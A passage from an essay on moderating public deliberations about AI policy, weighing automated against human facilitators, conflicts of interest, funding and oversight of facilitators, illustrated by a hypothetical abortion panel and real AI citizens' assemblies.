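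In a second test, Tsirmpas and colleagues asked the models to predict when a real facilitator had stepped in. One model identified 99% of these moments, but it predicted an intervention almost every time. Another identified about 10%. A much smaller program, which the researchers trained on records of facilitated discussions, identified 56%, but only 40% of the interventions it predicted had happened. How often an AI facilitator intervenes could therefore depend heavily on which model the organisers choose.

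These results probably don't describe the best current systems. The six models tested were all open models with generic instructions, well behind the leading commercial models of 2026. The ten people were computational social scientists who had studied facilitation for the task, and professional facilitators might have intervened more. Both the people and the models saw only short excerpts, and someone who had been in the room for an hour would know much more.

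Language models may do better when their task is narrower. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) reports that a bot widened the range of arguments by adding missing ones, even when participants knew it was an AI. Stanford's prompts do something similar but draw only on arguments that people have already checked. This is safer, but the software can't supply an argument that the organisers forgot.

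### Neutral because it has no stake

One attraction of software moderators is that they have no political or religious affiliations. Brown Institute's *Self-Moderating Online Focus Groups and Deliberation*, a page about a grant for the Stanford platform, lists "a biased moderator" among the problems the project would address. A timer is neutral in aim because it has no opinions, and it treats everyone alike. But a program's effects can be as far from neutral as a person's.

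Like the two-minute limit at table four, a 45-second limit favours views that are quick to explain. Stanford's developers also considered a queue that gave some speakers priority, which divided speaking time slightly more equally. They chose the simple queue because participants could see how it worked. That was reasonable, but it gave up some equality of speaking time for a process that looked fair.

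The list of arguments matters even more. If the company leaves out the argument that its assistant shouldn't discuss abortion at all, the software will never prompt anyone to consider it. The platform also doesn't correct false statements, so if a participant wrongly says that the assistant knows every user's age, only another participant or the briefing material can correct the mistake.

Toxicity scores are the most delicate default setting on this topic. Whoever sets the threshold decides which sentences a supervisor has to review. A filter that reacts to "killed" or "murder" will flag opponents of abortion for stating their position, but not someone who calls them backward in polite language. Letting the other participants vote on whether a remark was abusive doesn't necessarily help, since they may simply dislike the speaker's opinion. Stanford used scores from Perspective API, a Google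 tool, until 2026 and has since switched to its own scoring service.

The choices are harder to find in a language model. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, argue for using AI in deliberation, but they acknowledge that models lean towards Western cultural values and tend to flatter users. They also say that minority views are often underrepresented in models' training text and in the summaries models write. A panel that includes recent immigrants or strict religious believers therefore has a reason to distrust a summary, even if nobody at the company has tried to influence it.

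A strong argument for automation is that human facilitators have biases too, and these vary from table to table, as they did in São Tomé. A rule-based moderator behaves the same way in every room. Anyone can inspect its settings and run it again, whereas nobody can repeat a human facilitator's session with a single gesture changed. If a participant complains that he had less time than others, the log will show whether he is right.

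Software also allows experiments that would be awkward with human facilitators. Stanford's platform withholds some of its prompts at random so researchers can test whether prompts make people speak. The company could randomly give half its rooms 90-second turns, then compare the recommendations from the two halves. It would learn little from only six rooms, but a large programme could measure the effect of nearly every default setting.

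Consistency has a drawback, though, because errors in the same direction don't cancel out. Suppose each human facilitator moves support for a proposal by ten points, half of them up and half down at random. Across 300 assemblies, the average would typically be off by only about 0.6 points. If a program moves every group two points in the same direction, the average is off by two points, however many assemblies use it. Human facilitators often share biases as well, so software isn't always worse. But with software a shared bias is certain, and organisers can detect it only by changing the settings and comparing the results.

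The reply is also weaker for a language model than for a timer, because a model can write different statements from the same opinions and its developer may update it between events. Tessler and colleagues accept that this opacity and unpredictability can undermine the legitimacy of the system's output. To make an audit possible, an organiser would have to keep the exact version of the model, the instructions and every draft. The auditor could then give the system four opinions in favour of silence and two in favour of condemning abortion, reverse the numbers, and check over many runs whether the two dissenters get the same space whichever side they are on.

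### A model that moderates a discussion of itself

The company in this example makes an AI assistant, so it may be tempted to have the assistant's model run the panel. The model would then summarise a discussion about how it should behave.

Using a company's own model to draft a group's statement could bias the result even if the model has no preferences. Suppose the company has trained it to answer questions about abortion by setting out both sides. When the model drafts a statement for a discussion group, it may present "the assistant should present both sides" as common ground because that is how it writes about abortion. The company would then read the statement as public support for its existing policy.

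Even if the program has no stake in the outcome, the company does. It would prefer some recommendations to others for financial, reputational and legal reasons, and it controls the model's training and instructions. The mediators' code would probably treat an employee's tie to the company as a conflict of interest, and it would be odd to hold the company's software to a lower standard than its staff.

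The problem gets worse if a company trains a model on the results. Projects such as Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI have trained models on principles that members of the public helped choose. If a company used its current model to write up such principles, that model's tendencies could pass to the next one and appear to have public approval.

Using another developer's model removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but a competitor has interests of its own, and large models are trained on much of the same text. The company can check for bias by giving the same opinions to its own model, models from two other developers, and a person who works for none of these developers. If only the company's model leaves out the complaint about dodging, the company has reason to doubt that model. If all three models leave it out and the person includes it, the company shouldn't rely on any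 of them.

### What to hand over

Automated moderators and mediators do little of the design work that Jigsaw's facilitators considered most of their job. People still choose the question, recruit the participants and decide what counts as a result. Gelauff and colleagues see potential in having AI draft agendas for human experts to vet. Even with vetting, this would need care on a panel about AI, because experts find it easier to correct an argument in the draft than to notice a missing one.

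Managing speaking turns and keeping time are the tasks best suited to automation, and automating them saves a lot of money. In December 2022, Stanford's platform hosted a deliberation on bullying in virtual worlds for people in 32 countries, in 19 languages, with 1,736 hours of scheduled discussion. At $500 for an eight-hour day, human moderators would have cost about $108,500 for those hours alone, and the organisers would have had to find and train people who spoke each language.

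Deliberating online has some drawbacks regardless of the moderator. Gelauff and colleagues admit that they haven't managed to reproduce the friendships people form over coffee and meals. They also note that some participants have no quiet place at home. A woman may not want to talk about her abortion while her parents are in the next room.

Summaries are a harder case. Enríquez and colleagues argue that software can sort and condense thousands of contributions that would otherwise need teams of trained people, at a small cost per extra participant. They still think language models should not be directly involved in formal democratic decisions. With sixty participants, the company doesn't need to save that labour. It could have a human facilitator write each summary first, because a facilitator who started from a model's draft might just tidy it up. A model could then compare the summary with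 the transcript and list anything missing. Participants would review and correct both the summary and the list before anything went to the company.

Software is least suited to handling a remark such as one participant accusing another of killing a child. On Stanford's platform, the accusation might trigger the filter, then a poll of the room, then a message to a supervisor who is watching several rooms. By then the accused woman may have left. For this panel, the company should let the software manage the speaking queue but still put a trained person in each of the six rooms, which takes four fewer people than it needed for ten tables.

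## Who appoints, pays and checks the facilitator

If the company hires a trained facilitator for each of its six online rooms, it might find six who have no opinion on what an assistant should say about abortion and who treat every participant fairly. Outsiders could still reasonably distrust the result, because the company wrote the question, pays the facilitators and may hire them again. Neither the participants nor the people who use the assistant had a say in any of this.

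A facilitator is legitimate when the people her work affects have good reason to accept her authority over the discussion. That depends partly on how she got the job. If one football club hired the referee, the other would object even if he went on to get every decision right, because it couldn't know beforehand that he would.

Landemore (2026) makes a similar point about safety testing in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, written with Audrey Tang. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators ongoing access to their systems. Landemore and Tang reply that evaluators can't reassure a rival if the labs hire them and set the risk thresholds they apply. The company's facilitators are in much the same position, since the company both employed them and decided what they would ask.

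### A market in facilitation

*Can the market help the forum?* (2008), by Carolyn Hendriks and Carson, examines the growing market in which consultants compete to design and run deliberative events for governments. Hendriks and Carson thought the market could help, because competition spreads methods and rewards new ones, but they worried that commercial pressure could harm democratic ideals. A consultant who sells one method has a reason to recommend it whether or not it suits the question. Some methods, including Deliberative Polling, are trademarked.

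The sociologist Caroline Lee studied American public engagement consultants for *Do-It-Yourself Democracy* (2015) and found that they were mostly sincere. But clients often hired them when an unpopular decision was coming, such as budget cuts, and a well-run discussion could turn anger into acceptance. This criticism applies even when the facilitator is impartial, because a discussion of which library to close leaves out the people who think the town should close none.

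AI companies have a similar reason to pay for deliberation. In *Toward Representative AI Governance* (2026), Kris Rose, who worked on governance at Meta and is now at IBM, argues for much more public consultation on AI and expects it to "ease anxiety, and boost adoption", among other benefits. He may be right, but a company that commissions a panel for that reason will be disappointed if the members leave more hostile to its product than they arrived.

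The prospect of being hired again could give a facilitation firm a strong financial incentive to please the company. Suppose the firm would earn $100,000 from the company's future panels, and thinks that a report the company likes would raise its chance of getting that work from 50% to 70%. Pleasing the company is then worth $20,000 to the firm. That is nearly as much as the facilitators' total fees if the firm sends eleven of them for four days at $500 a day each, which comes to $22,000.

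Professionals reply that their reputation depends on independence. A firm that delivered the conclusions its clients wanted would soon have trouble attracting participants, and then clients. IAP2, an international association for people who run public participation, has a code of ethics that commits members to advocating for the process and never for a particular outcome. Facilitators also have to be paid by someone, because otherwise only people with plenty of free time or a strong cause would facilitate.

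The last point is clearly true. The argument about reputation is weaker, because other commissioners usually choose the next facilitator. A firm known for getting angry residents through a difficult weekend without open conflict may win plenty of work. Reputation restrains only behaviour that outsiders can see, so the argument is mainly a reason for firms to publish more about how they work.

### Who was behind six AI deliberations

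The newest example is the Snohomish County assembly on AI, which met in May and June 2026. The organisers selected 40 residents, which is the figure New America gives. According to Barrett and Greene's *A New Way to Hear from the Public*, 32 came on the first day and 29 finished.

The facilitator, Civic Genius, is a programme of the National Civic League. It was looking for places to try civic assemblies, and a university centre suggested two county councilmembers, a Republican and a Democrat known for working across party lines. The Herald's *Help the county write rules for AI’s robots* (2026) adds that these two proposed AI as the subject and that the council voted 3–1 for the assembly. Five foundations, which Barrett and Greene don't name, paid for it, so the county couldn't buy a favourable report. But Civic Genius had its own reason to want the assembly to succeed, since the National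 Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly* invites other cities and counties to get in touch.

According to the same page, members would consider how the county should use AI "to make services more effective and efficient". That wording assumes the county should use AI, but some members arrived thinking it shouldn't. In KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026), Hillary Moralez said she had hoped to "basically just stop everything" but came to understand that this was "completely not an option". It isn't clear whether other members persuaded her or she inferred it from the wording of the question.

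Another member, Jessica Rhodes, complained that the facilitators were "very dismissive about our environmental concerns" and kept steering people back to the subject. Jillian Youngblood, who directs Civic Genius, defended them in Sanford (2026), *Citizens work together to come up with their county’s AI policies*, saying they had to stay with the remit, the specific question on which the council wanted guidance. Both could be right, because facilitators who hold everyone to a narrow remit treat people equally but still push some concerns aside. This remit wasn't obviously that narrow, though, since the National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI* had listed environmental considerations among the topics for discussion. Rhodes and a few others wrote environmental recommendations in their own time, and after some back-and-forth the facilitators agreed to attach them as an appendix.

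The county executive kept county staff away to protect the deliberation's independence. Several members regretted this because they wanted to question the people whose work they were writing rules for. One councilmember had recommended sending IT staff. Staff could have answered questions as witnesses without helping to run the deliberation.

Small influences could matter in the final vote, where a recommendation needed 80% to pass. One proposal, that the county should use AI as a tool for employees and not to replace whole departments, got 79%. If all 29 members voted, 23 supported it, and it would have passed with one more vote.

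The organiser of a Swiss assembly had closer ties to AI. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes four days of discussion in November 2025 among 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland. The center, part of a technical university in Lausanne, organised the assembly with the University of Geneva and shared the cost with a foundation, Stiftung Mercator Schweiz. Demoscan, an association that specialises in deliberation, designed and facilitated it. Two team members belonged to both Demoscan and the University of Geneva, so the university wasn't an outside check on the facilitators.

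The center's own professor, Marcel Salathé, gave the introductory talk on AI and spoke again the next day. The members' 20 proposals included lasting public funding for AI research and named EPFL as the first example of a recipient. The members' reported view of AI had also become more favourable by the end, by a statistically significant amount. This doesn't prove that anyone steered them, since public research funding is a sensible thing to want and people may warm to a technology as they learn about it. But there was no second group with a different host and speakers, so nobody can separate the effect of learning about AI from the effect of learning about it from EPFL.

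Meta has worked with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab on several public forums about AI. One of them, described in Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, brought together 503 people in India and the United States in November 2025 to discuss AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user. It's hard to tell who was in charge. Meta writes that it conducted the forum in partnership with Stanford and that five other companies took part. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In* describes the lab as the convener and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, as an adviser. Collective Intelligence Project's *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* describes the nonprofit as convening people together with the lab and the companies. These accounts are compatible if everyone helped, but a participant with a complaint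 about the briefing materials wouldn't know who had the final say.

Stanford's automated moderator ran the discussions, so there was no human facilitator who might want another contract. The lab, however, has a continuing relationship with Meta, as its list of *Artificial Intelligence Deliberative Experiments* shows. Six companies may be harder to please than one, but they probably want similar things on this subject. The forum's guiding questions were how people should use AI agents and where users see the most value in them, not whether companies should build them.

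In Collective Constitutional AI, published in 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans what principles an AI assistant should follow. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and can add their own, but can't reply to one another. There were no table facilitators, and because participants didn't exchange reasons, the process was closer to a survey that respondents helped write than to a deliberation. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Anthropic turned the most widely supported statements into a "constitution", a list of principles, and trained a model on it.

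The organisers still did a facilitator's work behind the website. They wrote seed statements to give the first visitors something to vote on and show them what kind of statement was wanted. They removed submissions they judged irrelevant, duplicate or offensive. Afterwards they merged similar statements and reworded others to suit the training method. The average participant voted on only about 34 statements, so it mattered which ones the organisers let through.

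Judging relevance gave the moderators the most room for influence. If someone had written "companies shouldn't sell assistants that give moral advice", a moderator could in good faith have rejected it as being about companies rather than how a model should behave. The Snohomish facilitators did the same kind of thing when they brought members back to the remit, except that here no one would be in the room to object. Anthropic did publish its method and acknowledged that the work involved many subjective choices.

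| | Who ordered it | Who paid | Who facilitated | Facilitators' training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snohomish County, 2026 | Civic Genius, with the county council's support | Five foundations | Eight people working with Civic Genius | Local coverage doesn't describe it |
| EPFL, 2025 | EPFL AI Center, with the University of Geneva | EPFL AI Center and Stiftung Mercator Schweiz | Demoscan | The final report names facilitators but doesn't describe their training |
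| Forum on AI agents, 2025 | Meta, Stanford and five other companies | Presumably the companies | Stanford's software | None needed at the tables; Stanford has published how the software works |
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | Anthropic, with the Collective Intelligence Project | Presumably Anthropic | Nobody; the organisers seeded and moderated statements | Not applicable |

Campaigning organisations also commission deliberations. Connected by Data, now the interim secretariat of the Citizens' Track, campaigns for communities to have more say over data and AI. In 2023, it organised a People's Panel on AI, in which eleven members of the public followed events held around the British government's AI Safety Summit and then made recommendations. The organisation had no product to protect, but it had a reason to want the panel to look successful.

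European Alternatives was more open about its cause. According to its page *DDC Online Assembly 1*, its May 2026 online assembly asked who owns the digital world and what it would mean "to reclaim it collectively". It provided 15 facilitators for groups of about 20, and its speakers covered data colonialism and AI's harm to the environment. The page doesn't describe how the facilitators trained. Readers of the results can at least allow for the slant, which is harder when a question sounds neutral but assumes that people want AI agents.

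### Choosing the facilitators

An open competition makes the choice of facilitator easier to defend, because other firms can see the criteria and object to them. Culver City, in California, used one to pick the organisation that designed and facilitated its 2026 civic assembly on the city budget. The commissioner still picks the winner and may prefer the bidder who seems least likely to cause trouble, though publishing the scores would help a little.

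The facilitators should also declare their interests. For the abortion panel, that means any money from the company in the past few years, any work they are bidding for, and any public position on abortion or AI. A facilitator's religion shouldn't be on the list, since it's a poor guide to what she thinks an assistant should say.

Declaring a conflict of interest tells people about it but doesn't remove it. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, goes further in *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions* (2020). It advises governments that a team at arm's length from the commissioner should run the process and make the final decisions about how it works. Depending on the context, a board of people with different viewpoints should oversee the team.

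The AI company could set up a board with two opponents of abortion, two supporters, and two people who doubt that assistants should discuss moral questions at all. Organisations on each side would name their own members, because the company might otherwise choose the most agreeable people. The board would approve the facilitators, the question and the briefing materials. In Snohomish, such a board might have noticed that the process had no place for participants who opposed any use of AI.

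Activists may try to block every candidate who isn't on their side, so the board needs a way to choose facilitators that doesn't require agreement. For ten tables, the company could shortlist fourteen qualified people. The opponents of abortion would strike out two names and the supporters another two, without giving reasons, and the remaining ten would get the work. This would let each side remove the people it trusted least, though neither could pick its favourites.

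The board should also decide whether the company can use the same facilitators again. Banning repeat work would remove facilitators' incentive to please the company, but it would also lose experience that is hard to replace. Leaving the decision to the board lets good facilitators return, and pleasing the company won't be enough to get them rehired.

### What rotation can average out

Any selection process will miss some facilitators' biases. Assigning facilitators to tables by lot at least prevents the company from sending its favourite to its sharpest critics. The company can also rotate facilitators between tables, so that no group spends the whole event with the same one.

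Call the number of points by which a facilitator moves her table's support for some proposal her slant. Suppose slants average zero, are independent of one another, and have a standard deviation of 10 points. A table that keeps one facilitator for four sessions gets the whole of her slant, which will typically be about 10 points one way or the other. If four facilitators take one session each and have equal influence, their slants partly cancel, and the spread of the average is

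10/√4 = 5 points.

Now suppose that all four facilitators also lean 8 points towards the company's existing policy, perhaps because they learned the job at the same firm. Rotation doesn't reduce this shared slant, because the average of four eights is still eight. When the shared and individual slants are combined, the typical error at the table is √(8² + 5²), or 9.4 points, compared with √(8² + 10²), or 12.8, without rotation. Adding more people from that firm soon stops helping, since even a hundred would leave an error of 8.1.

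Hiring from different firms helps more. If each firm has its own slant, and these slants vary independently with a spread of 8 points, hiring one facilitator from each of four firms reduces the shared part to 8/√4, or 4 points. The typical error falls to √(4² + 5²), or 6.4 points. But the firms' slants may not be independent, because their staff may have similar degrees, live in the same few cities and believe that talking things over makes people more reasonable. If facilitators from all four firms admire AI, hiring from different firms does not reduce that slant. The company should therefore look for differences relevant to the question, such as what candidates think of AI assistants. The board could ask candidates for their views in confidence and balance the team without telling participants which facilitator holds which view.

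Rotation also does less for the whole panel than for a single table. With ten tables, the panel's overall result already averages the slants of ten facilitators, and that average has a spread of 10/√10, or about 3 points, whether or not they rotate. Rotation matters most when one group works on behalf of the whole panel. At the EPFL assembly, five working groups each drafted objectives and proposals on one issue. The full assembly debated and voted on the results, but a facilitator who stayed with one group could have influenced much of what the assembly voted on.

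Changing facilitators also has drawbacks. Each new facilitator has to work out again why a participant isn't speaking, and that participant may have been about to trust the previous one.

A shared slant is dangerous mainly because it looks like agreement. Youngblood was pleased that different groups in Snohomish had similar ideas, and told Barrett and Greene that this suggests the ideas will have broad appeal. They may, but the groups had also heard the same speakers and worked with the same team of facilitators, and either could explain the similarity.

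The company should mix firms on one panel to limit the effect of any one firm's bias, though this won't reveal which firm is biased. When opinion is evenly divided, tables of six differ by about 20 percentage points by chance, depending on who sits where. If two firms ran five tables each, the gap between their results would have to be about 40 points for a standard test to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

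### Watching the facilitators and replacing them

Recordings let an auditor check complaints. If a participant says that the facilitator asked only one side for reasons, the auditor can count how often the facilitator asked each side. But a woman is less likely to talk about her abortion if she is being recorded, and she would be right to wonder who will hear it. The board could hold the recordings itself, keep them from the company, delete them after a month and erase passages when a speaker asks. In Snohomish, reporters sat in on the small groups after agreeing not to name participants when they described the discussions, so the public could learn how the facilitators behaved without learning who the speakers were.

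Outside observers are most useful if they had no part in the event, but this is hard to arrange. The Herald had promised readers that the Federation for Innovation in Democracy would independently evaluate the Snohomish assembly, but the federation's North American branch also advised on the design, so it would be judging its own advice. The KNKX reporter had spoken to the members about earlier stories on local governments' use of ChatGPT, and those stories had helped prompt the assembly. Barrett and Greene disclose that they wrote their article in partnership with Civic Marketplace, whose chief executive had addressed the assembly as an expert. The reporter still published Rhodes's complaint, so taking part doesn't always stop an observer from reporting criticism. But an evaluator who arrives after the design is finished will find it easier to call the design a mistake.

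Participants' ratings are easy to collect, and most organisers do so. At the EPFL assembly, 39 members rated the neutrality of the facilitation at 10.1 out of 11 on average. They gave EPFL itself 9.8, and Demoscan with the University of Geneva 9.4. These high ratings are evidence that facilitators didn't openly take sides, but they are much weaker evidence against a slant that nobody noticed, because people can't easily rate the absence of an argument they never heard. Participants may also look less hard for bias in a host they already trust. In the center's own survey before the assembly, 57% of respondents trusted universities to develop AI responsibly, while only 10% trusted technology companies.

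Averages can also hide a small unhappy group. An average score of 9.4 from 39 people could mean that 35 gave a ten and four gave a four. If those four are the only opponents of AI in the room, the average is the wrong number to look at. A better survey would report scores separately for people who won and lost the main votes, and ask whether they had wanted to discuss anything but couldn't.

These checks have little force unless someone can replace a facilitator during the event. In Carson's examples, newDemocracy decided to replace one facilitator and participants insisted on replacing another. The company shouldn't hold this power alone, because a facilitator who lets members criticise the company would then risk her job. Giving it to the participants at each table is also risky, because four people who want the assistant to stay out of the abortion debate could vote to remove a facilitator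 who keeps making time for the two who don't.

A safer arrangement would let any participant complain in private and have the board decide on the complaint within a day, after hearing the recording and talking to the facilitator. The company would need one or two trained people in reserve, each costing $2,000 for a four-day event at $500 a day. It should tell participants about the arrangement on the first morning, before anyone has a reason to use it.
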